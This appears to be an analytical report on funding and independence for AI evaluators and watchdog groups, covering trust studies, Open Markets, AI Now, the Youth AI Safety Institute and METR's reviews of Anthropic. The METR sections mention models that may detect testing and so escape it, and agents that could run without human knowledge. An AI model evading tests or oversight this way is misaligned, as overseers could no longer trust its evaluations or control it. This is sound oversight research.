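| The company supplying the data had waived that right | +12% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages because Barrios and colleagues converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "somewhat" as a 20 per cent change and "seriously" as 50 per cent. As in Kesselheim's experiment, respondents knew the survey was about conflicts of interest.

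A fee a hundred times as large lowered trust by only seven percentage points more, so an organization may gain little credibility by keeping its company contracts small. The company's right to review the paper lowered trust the most. If that carries over to AI, METR may have lost more trust by letting Anthropic redact its report than it would have lost by taking a fee without allowing redactions.

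Waiving the right to review raised trust by about 20 per cent among economists but only 3 per cent among the public, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Organizations that advertise their editorial independence may therefore gain more trust from specialists than from the public.

Hidden conflicts also hurt researchers who have none, because readers who suspect that some papers have undisclosed conflicts will trust every paper a little less. Suppose readers expect a share λ of papers to have conflicts, and learning of a conflict lowers their trust in a paper by a further share r. In Barrios and colleagues' model, a paper with a conflict is worth a fraction r/(1 − λ(1 − r)) less to them than one without.

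In the survey, learning that a paper had a conflict of interest reduced readers' trust in it by 28 per cent. A leading economics journal had potential conflicts in 39 per cent of its papers. If that share is typical, readers should trust a conflicted paper 39 per cent less than one they know is clean, and a clean paper about 18 per cent more than one they know nothing about. An organization that refuses company money can expect that 18 per cent gain only if readers believe it has no other conflicts. Convincing them may be difficult, since only 2 per cent of the economists surveyed thought their own profession disclosed its conflicts properly.

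Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. One study of a supermarket merger had an author who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company in a similar case. Learning this reduced trust by 23 per cent among economists who specialize in such cases and by 39 per cent among financial economists. For a study of a trading strategy whose author had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15 per cent among financial economists and by 36 per cent among the merger specialists. If AI researchers behave similarly, they will underestimate how much an evaluator's ties bother outsiders.

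### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Evaluators who take company money can disclose it and leave readers to adjust for possible bias, but disclosure can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and listeners still did not discount it enough.

Disclosing an adviser's financial incentive can make a listener more sceptical but less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a jar of coins is worth $20, and the adviser earns more if the listener overestimates its value. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24, and the listener, who is slightly wary, guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $30, and the listener takes off $4 and guesses $26.

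Cain and colleagues gave two reasons for the extra bias: advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and they feel morally freer to mislead after disclosing the conflict. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again found that disclosure could backfire.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some of these experiments suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has earlier findings to defend, but the objection is a good one for AI testing, because a biased evaluator may sincerely believe their own report.

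Reputation may restrain advisers better than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers had a reason to exaggerate the value of a jar of coins. Concern for their reputation reduced the bias in their advice, but disclosure did not. An AI evaluator that publishes under its own name also has a reputation to protect, but this will restrain it only if someone can later find out that a report was wrong.

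### Charities and campaign groups

There is less experimental evidence on campaign groups, and some of it concerns foreign money rather than company money. *How is Civil Society Perceived Locally?* (2024), by the democracy and human rights organization Freedom House, covers both. In an online survey in nine countries, Freedom House showed people pairs of invented human rights groups, which varied in funding, age, mission and recent activity, and asked which was more trustworthy.

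Brazilians were 15 per cent less likely to choose a group funded by large corporations than one funded by community sources, and Poles were 12 per cent less likely. The gap was between 5 and 10 per cent in the Philippines, while Colombians showed little preference between the two.

Refusing corporate money may not help a group that replaces it with money people like even less. Brazilians were 26 per cent less likely, and Poles 18 per cent less likely, to choose a group funded by foreign governments than one with community funding. Brazilians distrusted their own government's money about as much as corporate money. They were also about 20 per cent more likely to choose a 20-year-old group than one founded in the past five years, so a new group that refuses corporate money could still seem less trustworthy than an old one that accepts it.

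The survey's samples were not representative and tended to be young and urban. Freedom House also asked about large corporations in general, and people would probably object more to money from a company the group was supposed to be watching.

A group's politics can matter more to people than its funding. In *Foreign Agents?*, Efrat and Yair (2024) ran an experiment with 2,613 Israelis. Participants saw foreign-funded groups as only slightly more threatening than locally funded ones, and no more in need of restriction. They reacted much more strongly to groups from the other side of politics. Similarly, an organization that campaigns against AI companies may persuade few new people by refusing the companies' money if most readers have already decided whether they like its aims.

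No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI evaluator more if it takes no company money. Researchers could fairly easily run one by showing people the same safety report with different statements about what the evaluator received, such as a fee from the developer, free access to its model but no fee, or a foundation grant. They should not tell participants that the experiment is about funding.

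### How much belief a paid tester deserves

Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that doctors had less faith in even large, well-designed trials when a company was named as the funder. Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not its funding disclosure. The NEJM essay argued that the doctors were right to be sceptical. Its case is stronger, because an abstract can describe rigorous methods without mentioning that the company left other, disappointing trials unpublished.

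A conflict of interest does not always produce bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) studied film reviews in media outlets owned by News Corp. and Time Warner and found no bias towards films from the same group. Readers who discounted those reviews because of the ownership would have been mistaken.

How much to discount a report also depends on what it found. Suppose 700 of 1,000 products are safe. An independent tester passes 90 per cent of the safe products and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A tester paid by the manufacturers passes 95 per cent of the safe products and 50 per cent of the unsafe ones.

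| | Independent tester | Paid tester |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products passed | 630 | 665 |
| Unsafe products passed | 60 | 150 |
| Probability that a passed product is safe | 91% | 82% |
| Safe products failed | 70 | 35 |
| Unsafe products failed | 240 | 150 |
| Probability that a failed product is unsafe | 77% | 81% |

A pass from the paid tester is weaker evidence than a pass from the independent tester, but it still raises the probability that a product is safe from 70 to 82 per cent. A failure from the paid tester is slightly stronger evidence than a failure from the independent tester, because the paid tester rarely fails a safe product. The independent tester still protects the public much better, since it catches 240 of the 300 unsafe products and the paid tester catches 150.

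The paid tester is more believable when it fails a product only because its leniency also keeps it from failing safe ones. If it passed 90 per cent of the safe products, as the independent tester does, and still passed half of the unsafe ones, a product it failed would have only a 68 per cent chance of being unsafe.

A small difference in belief can also justify a large difference in behaviour. A buyer who wants to be 85 per cent sure that a product is safe would buy it after a pass from the independent tester but not after one from the paid tester. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could have become half as willing to prescribe a drug even if their trust in the trial fell by less than half.

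Readers follow this reasoning only partly. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, findings based on a company's private data lost less trust when they went against the industry, but they still lost 13 per cent. Some loss may be reasonable, because outsiders can't check private data. The Dutch psychiatrists rated bad news about the drug as more credible than good news (5.10 to 4.29), but the gap did not depend on whether a company had paid. They seem to have been suspicious of good news regardless of who paid.

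Critics of an industry can be biased too. Suppose a campaign group quick to see danger passes half of the safe products and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. A product that passes has a 96 per cent chance of being safe, but one that fails has only a 45 per cent chance of being unsafe. Even if the group takes no company money, readers should give its warnings less weight than those of either tester.

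## Open Markets and AI Now, policy institutes without corporate money

Open Markets and AI Now are American policy institutes that criticize technology companies and refuse corporate money. But Open Markets began as a team inside a think tank that Google helped fund, and AI Now once took money from Microsoft Research and DeepMind. Their histories allow a rough comparison of each organization with and without company money.

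### New America and the fine on Google

Open Markets, a programme at the Washington think tank New America, campaigned against monopolies. Its head, Barry Lynn, had been warning about concentrated economic power for 15 years. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chair of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017).

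In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. In a 150-word statement, Open Markets praised the fine and urged American authorities to examine Google too. *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017), a team member's account in The Intercept, reports that New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn within 72 hours that the whole team had to leave. The *New York Times* broke the story in late August, reporting that Schmidt had "communicated his displeasure" with the statement to Slaughter, as quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Debate About Google and Its Critics*.

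Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the implication that Google had lobbied for Open Markets' expulsion "absolutely false". She wrote that Google had known the team's views for years, and that the real problem was Lynn's repeated refusal to follow New America's standards of openness and collegiality. She had spent two months trying to make the team an independent programme under Lynn, and dismissed him when that failed.

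Lynn gave a different account in emails that The Intercept obtained. He wrote that he had understood from his conversation with Slaughter on 29 June that Google's reaction was the reason. She replied that she had told him repeatedly that it was not. Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, supported his version in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), but her account of what Schmidt had told Slaughter was second-hand.

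An exchange from a year earlier is better evidence, because New America itself released Slaughter's side. In June 2016, Open Markets was organizing a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Slaughter, who was about to meet Google's top lobbyist, complained that colleagues and Google had received no warning. She wrote that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". Whatever caused the split in 2017, New America's president had already asked a critic of Google to consider how the criticism might affect funding for other programmes.

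Lynn had been cautious too. Warren had first planned to give the speech at New America's annual conference, but Lynn discouraged this because it might make senior people uncomfortable. This was mild self-censorship about the speech's venue, not its content.

However, New America housed Open Markets for more than ten years while taking Google's money, and Warren did give the speech. Open Markets could criticize companies sharply for a long time despite its parent organization's corporate funding, though this may have become harder as the criticism attracted powerful supporters.

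### Open Markets on its own

The team became a separate nonprofit, the Open Markets Institute. It takes no corporate money "to avoid conflicts of interest", according to a fundraising page, Open Markets Institute's *Help Support the Center for Media and Digital Governance*, and relies on foundations and individual donors. ProPublica's *Open Markets Institute* collects its tax filings, which give these figures in millions of dollars:

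| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Open Markets has raised over $22 million without corporate money, which is more than Google and Schmidt's foundation had given the whole of New America by 2017. Its income is unsteady, though some of the swings may be due to accounting, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. In 2024 it spent $1 million more than it raised, which left it with reserves for less than six months of spending. Its filings begin with its split from New America, so they can't show whether the team gained or lost money by leaving.

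Outsiders also cannot fully check who funds the Open Markets Institute. Its *Funders and Supporters* (2021) lists 13 donors of more than $10,000, and four are anonymous, including two of the three that gave $500,000 or more. A $1 million gift would have equalled more than a third of the institute's income that year. The anonymous donors may have good reasons for withholding their names, but readers have to trust the institute because they cannot check whether any of these donors made a fortune from Google's competitors.

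Open Markets' record is clear on only one of the four measures for comparing organizations, its budget. Access matters little to it, because it can argue for breaking up a company without seeing the company's internal workings. Counting its unfavourable findings would be pointless, since it exists to oppose concentrated corporate power.

Open Markets has influenced policy partly through former staff who took government jobs. Lina Khan, its former legal director, became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021, and Miller, a former deputy director, became an adviser to the chair in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning groups. Both appointments came after the group refused corporate money, but they are hard to attribute to that refusal. Warren had endorsed Lynn's work in 2016, while New America was still taking Google's money, so the team's argument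 had an important supporter before the team gave up its link to the company. Khan's appointment also depended on having a president who wanted tougher antitrust enforcement.

Independence probably helped the team carry on. New America's president could expel a programme she decided was too much trouble, a risk the Open Markets Institute no longer faces.

### AI Now's refusal and its budget

AI Now began in 2017 at New York University. One of its founders, Meredith Whittaker, was working at Google at the time, according to NYU's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Its early funders included Microsoft Research, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the MacArthur and Sloan foundations, and several other charities, according to InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*.

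The AI Now Institute says it became independent and began refusing corporate money in mid-2022. It explains the refusal only briefly, describing technology companies as ones "whose practices and products our work is dedicated to examining". It does not mention a dispute with a funder. Because both changes happened at about the same time, either could explain any later difference in its work.

Tax filings can't show what the refusal cost AI Now. The institute was first part of a university and then operated under Aspiration, a nonprofit that received grants on its behalf, so it filed no separate returns. It gained its own tax-exempt status only in June 2025, and Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile drawn from official records, lists no financial return for it yet. These records also omit the size of the Microsoft and DeepMind grants.

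Foundations' announcements show only part of AI Now's funding. The Ford Foundation approved $170,000 for the year to February 2023 in April 2022, then $575,000 for roughly the next two years, raising its yearly support by more than half. In 2026, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced $2 million for AI Now's work on national security, and Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* added $500,000 from a fund that ten foundations share. AI Now's published list of staff, advisers and fellows grew from 14 people in late 2025 to 21 a year later. AI Now seems to have replaced the company money comfortably, although the largest grants came almost four years after it stopped taking any.

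### What AI Now has influenced

AI Now's most direct role in government came before it refused corporate money. In November 2021 the FTC appointed Whittaker and AI Now's two current directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, to advise it on AI. They worked in an informal strategy group that later disbanded. AI Now dates its refusal to mid-2022, so the refusal can't have led to the appointments. Khan, the FTC chair who announced them, had previously worked at Open Markets, which suggests that shared views on corporate power mattered more than either institute's funding rules.

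AI Now has stayed visible since. In an April 2023 report, it called for companies to prove that their AI products were not doing harm, and for stronger measures than audits. The institute reported that in autumn 2025 Kak spoke at the UN General Assembly and a colleague testified to Philadelphia's city council. It also responded to the court's remedies decision in the US government's case against Google. In October 2026 another colleague testified to New York's city council. In November AI Now sent Congress a statement on a jobs bill and published a guest report on the corporate structures of AI companies.

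These appearances show that officials want to hear from AI Now, but nobody has shown that any appearance changed a law or a company's behaviour. AI Now, like Open Markets, needs little from the companies.

### Access Now and money from technology companies

Access Now, an international digital rights group, takes some company money but still criticizes the industry. Companies supplied 16.65 per cent of its funding from 2010 to 2021, according to its *Our Funding, Transparency, and a Pathway to Sustainability*. Development agencies supplied 53 per cent and foundations 27 per cent. Much of the company money pays for its RightsCon conference and a digital security helpline. Access Now says no funder can influence its positions, and that it refuses US government money because of the possible risk to the people it helps.

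The group also publishes each grant it receives. For 2025, Access Now's *Funding* lists $340,000 from Meta, $275,000 from Apple, and $50,000 each from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. These total $715,000, or about 5 per cent of the roughly $15.7 million listed for that year. A few entries name no funder, so the true share may be slightly higher. Access Now depends much less on these companies than on Sida, Sweden's development agency, which gave more than four times as much as the four combined, though some of its money was for Access Now to pass on to others.

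Access Now was one of six civil society groups on the 56-expert panel that advised the European Commission on AI from 2018, while 26 members represented business. Access Now analyst Daniel Leufer says in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) that his organization called out the industry's dominance and pushed for "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would ban. The ethicist who led the work on red lines recalls that industry representatives threatened to leave if the document called any use "non-negotiable", and the panel dropped the idea. Access Now's funding doesn't explain that defeat, because a group that refused all corporate money would also have had only one seat.

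Other digital rights groups have older ties to the companies. The Australian academics Goldenfein and Mann traced these ties in *Tech money in civil society*, following both donations and money from class action settlements. When a settlement is too small to share among millions of users, a court can let the money go to charities that work on the same issue. The Digital Trust Foundation, created through a privacy settlement with Facebook, paid $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology and $100,000 each to three other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

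A ban on corporate donations might not cover settlement payments. They give a company less leverage than a yearly grant, since the company can't easily withdraw the money after criticism. But a group that hopes for a share of a settlement has a reason not to object that the settlement is too weak.

Goldenfein and Mann think company money probably favours demands that leave the companies' business model alone, such as giving people more control over their own data. In a passage reprinted in *Cooption* (barnoldlaw, 2022), they concede that they cannot directly demonstrate a link between the money and the groups' aims. The concession is important because civil liberties groups might make the same demands without company money.

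### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is much closer to the companies. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft supported it from the start with multi-year grants, and member companies pay a yearly contribution. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes two safeguards. The organization's main corporate funding is for general support, so a company can't pay for a particular project, and board members do not decide what individual projects conclude.

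But the board approves the overall research framework, and the bylaws give companies as many seats as nonprofits. If the board decides by majority vote, the company directors can block an agenda they dislike by voting together, without attaching conditions to their money.

The Partnership has taken some critical positions, such as opposing the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to jail before trial, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, though such software was not a main business of any of its founding companies. Access Now left in October 2020 after about a year as a member, because it found that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role". The Partnership's director replied that the Partnership was working closely with companies to change their behaviour. Access Now was taking money from some of the same companies when it resigned, so it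 was objecting to how little influence it had, not to company funding in itself.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the newest of these organizations, tests the products of its own funders. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films and technology for parents, launched it in May 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related funders", alongside investors and family foundations. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the institute's annual budget at $20 million, about five times what Open Markets spent in 2024.

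The institute says it alone controls its standards, tests and published results. Its rules bar funders' current employees, but not their former ones, from its board of advisers. Common Sense Media acknowledges on the institute's website that some funders make products the institute tests. The website lists the funders but not how much each gives, so readers can't tell whether the institute could survive if Anthropic or the OpenAI Foundation stopped funding it.

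Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's work on AI, answered questions about conflicts of interest by pointing to the group's record. It had rated ChatGPT-5 high risk and Anthropic's Claude moderate risk. Grok, whose maker is not among the named funders, got the worst rating, unacceptable risk. The ChatGPT-5 rating shows that Common Sense Media was willing to criticize OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the new money, because the group published its assessments of the main chatbots before it launched the institute.

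Common Sense Media had also worked with OpenAI on legislation by then. In January 2026 the two merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI, according to Common Sense Media. Reed says the institute will not campaign, but its parent organization will.

Later ratings will be more informative. If scores rise faster for the funders' products than for other companies' products, the cause could be safer products or gentler testing. The institute plans to publish some of its tests for developers to run. Letting outsiders repeat the tests and check the cause would do more for its credibility than another promise of independence.

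### How much refusal explains

Organizations that refuse company money tend to have different aims from those that accept it. Open Markets says its purpose is to end corporate control over the economy and democracy, and few large companies would fund that. The Partnership on AI exists to bring companies and their critics together, so it could hardly exclude the companies. If Open Markets is the harsher critic, its aims are enough to explain why, regardless of who funds it.

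The split from New America is more useful because it allows a comparison of largely the same people before and after. Lynn's team opposed Google's power both while its host took Google's money and after the split, so the money doesn't seem to have changed what the team believed. But it gave New America a reason to worry about what the team said, and New America could close the programme. For a critic inside a larger organization, company money in the parent's budget may therefore matter more than company money in the critic's own.

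To make a similar comparison for AI Now, someone would have to read its reports from before and after mid-2022 and rate how critical they were, ideally without knowing the dates. Even then, any difference might be because AI Now left the university.

Foundations also do not seem to have required grantees to refuse industry funding. In 2026, AI Now and the Partnership on AI each received $500,000 in the same funding round. MacArthur announced $1 million for New America alongside $2 million for AI Now. The foundations evidently thought that organizations with and without company money could both do useful work, or cared more about other things than funding sources.

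Refusing corporate money still removes one obvious line of attack on a policy institute and one source of pressure on it. Organizations that work from public information may give up very little by refusing. Researchers who build or test AI systems have fewer alternatives to industry funding. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who turned down money from Google, told EUobserver that avoiding industry funding in AI research was nearly impossible.

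### Dependence on a few foundations

Ordinary donors have not made up for the lack of corporate money. Individuals supplied only 2.3 per cent of Access Now's funding from 2010 to 2021. Open Markets says that thousands of people give to it each year, but all nine donors named on its 2021 list of large gifts are foundations or funds. The Engine Room's *Tipping the scales* (2020), a study of funding for groups working on technology and human rights, found that these groups typically rely on a few funders, who hold more power than the groups do from the start.

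Foundations have less reason than Google to object to what an institute writes about Google, unless they hold shares in AI companies, but they have their own aims. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, gave Open Markets $200,000 in 2019 and $150,000 in 2021. The grants were meant to support research and "advocacy directed at policymakers and regulators", according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Markets Institute*. The money was meant to advance a position that Open Markets already held, much as a company might fund a think tank that already agreed with it.

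Foundations can also influence what an institute studies. AI Now says its funding is generally not tied to specific projects, yet MacArthur's $2 million is for national security, and the $500,000 from the shared fund is for work on labour, climate and government. These are broad subjects, and AI Now may have proposed them. But if the foundations had preferred to fund research on AI in schools, AI Now might be hiring different people.

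AI Now takes no corporate money, but critics have attacked its foundation funding. In June 2024, two of its five funders were the Omidyar Network and Luminate, both founded by Pierre Omidyar. InfluenceWatch cites a report by the conservative *Daily Wire* that groups funded by Omidyar, including AI Now and Open Markets, used their influence to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. Readers who distrust Omidyar's politics will find this at least as troubling as a grant from Microsoft.

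Funders may also be making fewer decisions independently. The ten foundations behind the shared fund, Humanity AI, have promised $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Four of them, Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, have also funded AI Now separately. Cooperation can save applicants work and make larger grants possible. But if all four came to think poorly of AI Now, it could lose several funders at once, having already ruled out the corporate money that might have replaced theirs.

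## METR, an evaluator that takes no payment but depends on access

Open Markets and AI Now can work almost entirely from public information. METR, by contrast, studies what the most advanced AI systems can do and how well their developers control them, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Although METR refuses the companies' money, it still needs their permission to see that evidence.

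METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and tries to determine whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization in December 2023. Its staff test models before release, review companies' own risk reports, investigate incidents, and sometimes work inside a company for weeks.

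### Money, staff and free use of models

METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and takes no money from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of" frontier company employees. This means an employee can't direct someone else's money to METR either, for example through a charitable fund.

The rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, so people whose wealth depended on the companies could have paid for almost half of METR's work. The present rule prevents most of this, but as METR states it to donors, it covers employees and not investors.

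METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organization. METR also names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months. That is more than three times the yearly budget of the Youth AI Safety Institute, although donors may spread their payments over several years.

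The fees METR forgoes are probably small next to that sum. For its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. If a person-year cost $1 million, the bill would have been roughly $530,000, less than 1 per cent of what donors had promised.

Staffing is the harder problem, because judging a company's arguments about safety takes people who follow the latest research closely, and most of them could work for a frontier company instead. In the same appeal, METR described growing its team as the central constraint on its work, and said that fundraising limited its recruiting as AI companies' pay soared. METR now offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, but base salaries exclude shares, so joining METR may still mean giving up a lot of money.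 Refusing company funding has not stopped METR from hiring, though. Its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, written for donors, attributes the hiring of new researchers and an experienced chief operating officer to their support.

METR does accept free tokens from AI companies, which use these units of text to measure and charge for the use of their models. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and several companies have kept providing them when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" in its account of its funding but gives no dollar value, so readers can't tell how large the subsidy is. Donors could replace it, at least for models that anyone can pay to use, but they couldn't buy METR access to unreleased models or a company's internal records.

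### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and in May METR published a single report on all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The terms were a compromise, and the report is unusually frank about them.

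The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

But any company could leave the project silently until it approved the release of its information. It could read METR's private report before deciding, and withdraw if it disliked the findings. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but can't tell whether a fifth began and left, just as a doctor reading published drug trials can't tell how many others a company abandoned.

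Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Companies removed a number of details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons may harm the public most, because METR found that the companies' systems for monitoring their agents varied in quality, and readers will want to know which company's was worst.

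In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, and it distorts a report only if flattering claims face a lower standard. If an evaluator had ten weak, minor observations in a company's favour and ten against it, and dropped only the unfavourable ones, it could defend each omission, but readers would get a skewed picture. METR does not say how it treated weak claims in the companies' favour. It mentions the omissions while explaining how its need for good working relationships affected its judgment, so it is fair to ask whether it held both kinds of claim to the same standard.

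METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the terms suggests they are wrong. It also concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". An evaluator anxious to please the companies that give it access would probably not have disclosed most of this.

### How needing access resembles needing money

A reader commenting on METR's summary of the report argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, a company can influence an evaluator without ever paying it.

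Suppose an evaluator thinks that including a minor criticism would raise the chance of the company refusing the next assessment from 10 to 30 per cent. If the company pays $500,000 for each assessment, including the criticism costs the evaluator $100,000 on average. If the company pays nothing, the evaluator still loses a fifth of an assessment on average. An organization that exists to publish such assessments may care about that loss as much as a consultancy cares about the fee. Its staff may tell themselves that a small omission now will let them report something important later, and because they may be right, this pressure is harder to resist than a bribe.

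If METR lost access to one company after a quarrel, it could still pay its staff, test publicly available models and work with the other companies, whereas a small consultancy that lost its main client might have to close. A public promise of access also makes it harder for a company to end that access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, so expelling the team after a harsh report would attract attention. A right to leave silently lets a company avoid that attention, which is why it was such a large concession.

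Access also requires secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. Companies would probably share much less without such rules, and a serious leak could end METR's access. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. But the strictest rules also leave few people at METR able to see the evidence and challenge a colleague who has become too sympathetic to the company.

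### Criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic contain a good deal of criticism, which suggests that the need for access has not silenced it. Anthropic has let METR see more than most companies have, so any such silencing should show up in these reviews.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but called several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could detect that it was being tested, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

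The review METR published in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

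METR wrote two versions of each review, one of the document it first received and one of the revision Anthropic was planning, and advised readers to rely on the first. This is a simple and valuable safeguard, because if METR had published only its opinion of the revised document, Anthropic could have fixed the errors without readers ever knowing about them. However, Anthropic's report drew heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, did not address whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

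In both reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. An evaluator might do this to look independent without risking its access. An honest evaluator would also do this if Anthropic had reached the right conclusion by a poor argument. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a risk can be too high without causing a catastrophe within a few months.

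Anthropic still let a METR team begin work at the company on 12 August, three months after the May review and a month before Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators. This is some of the best evidence that METR can criticize a company and keep its access. Anthropic may have tolerated the criticism more easily because METR had endorsed the conclusion each time.

### The November assessment and its redactions

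The August team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, test scores and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

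METR was open about the uncertainty, saying it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, Anthropic's version of a public index of AI capabilities, gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR published this result too and offered two possible explanations. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or Anthropic tuned its models to tests less than its competitors did.

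Anthropic might not have disliked this finding. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest sale of its kind ever. Investors might find a doubling of the pace attractive, though it would alarm people who fear losing control of AI.

The same day, METR released a second report that was more clearly unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

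They could say so because they had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with that of the public version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

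Although 1.97 is almost two, a confident denial differs substantively from an admission of doubt, and no outsider could have discovered that difference from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review but apparently left its own private wording in.

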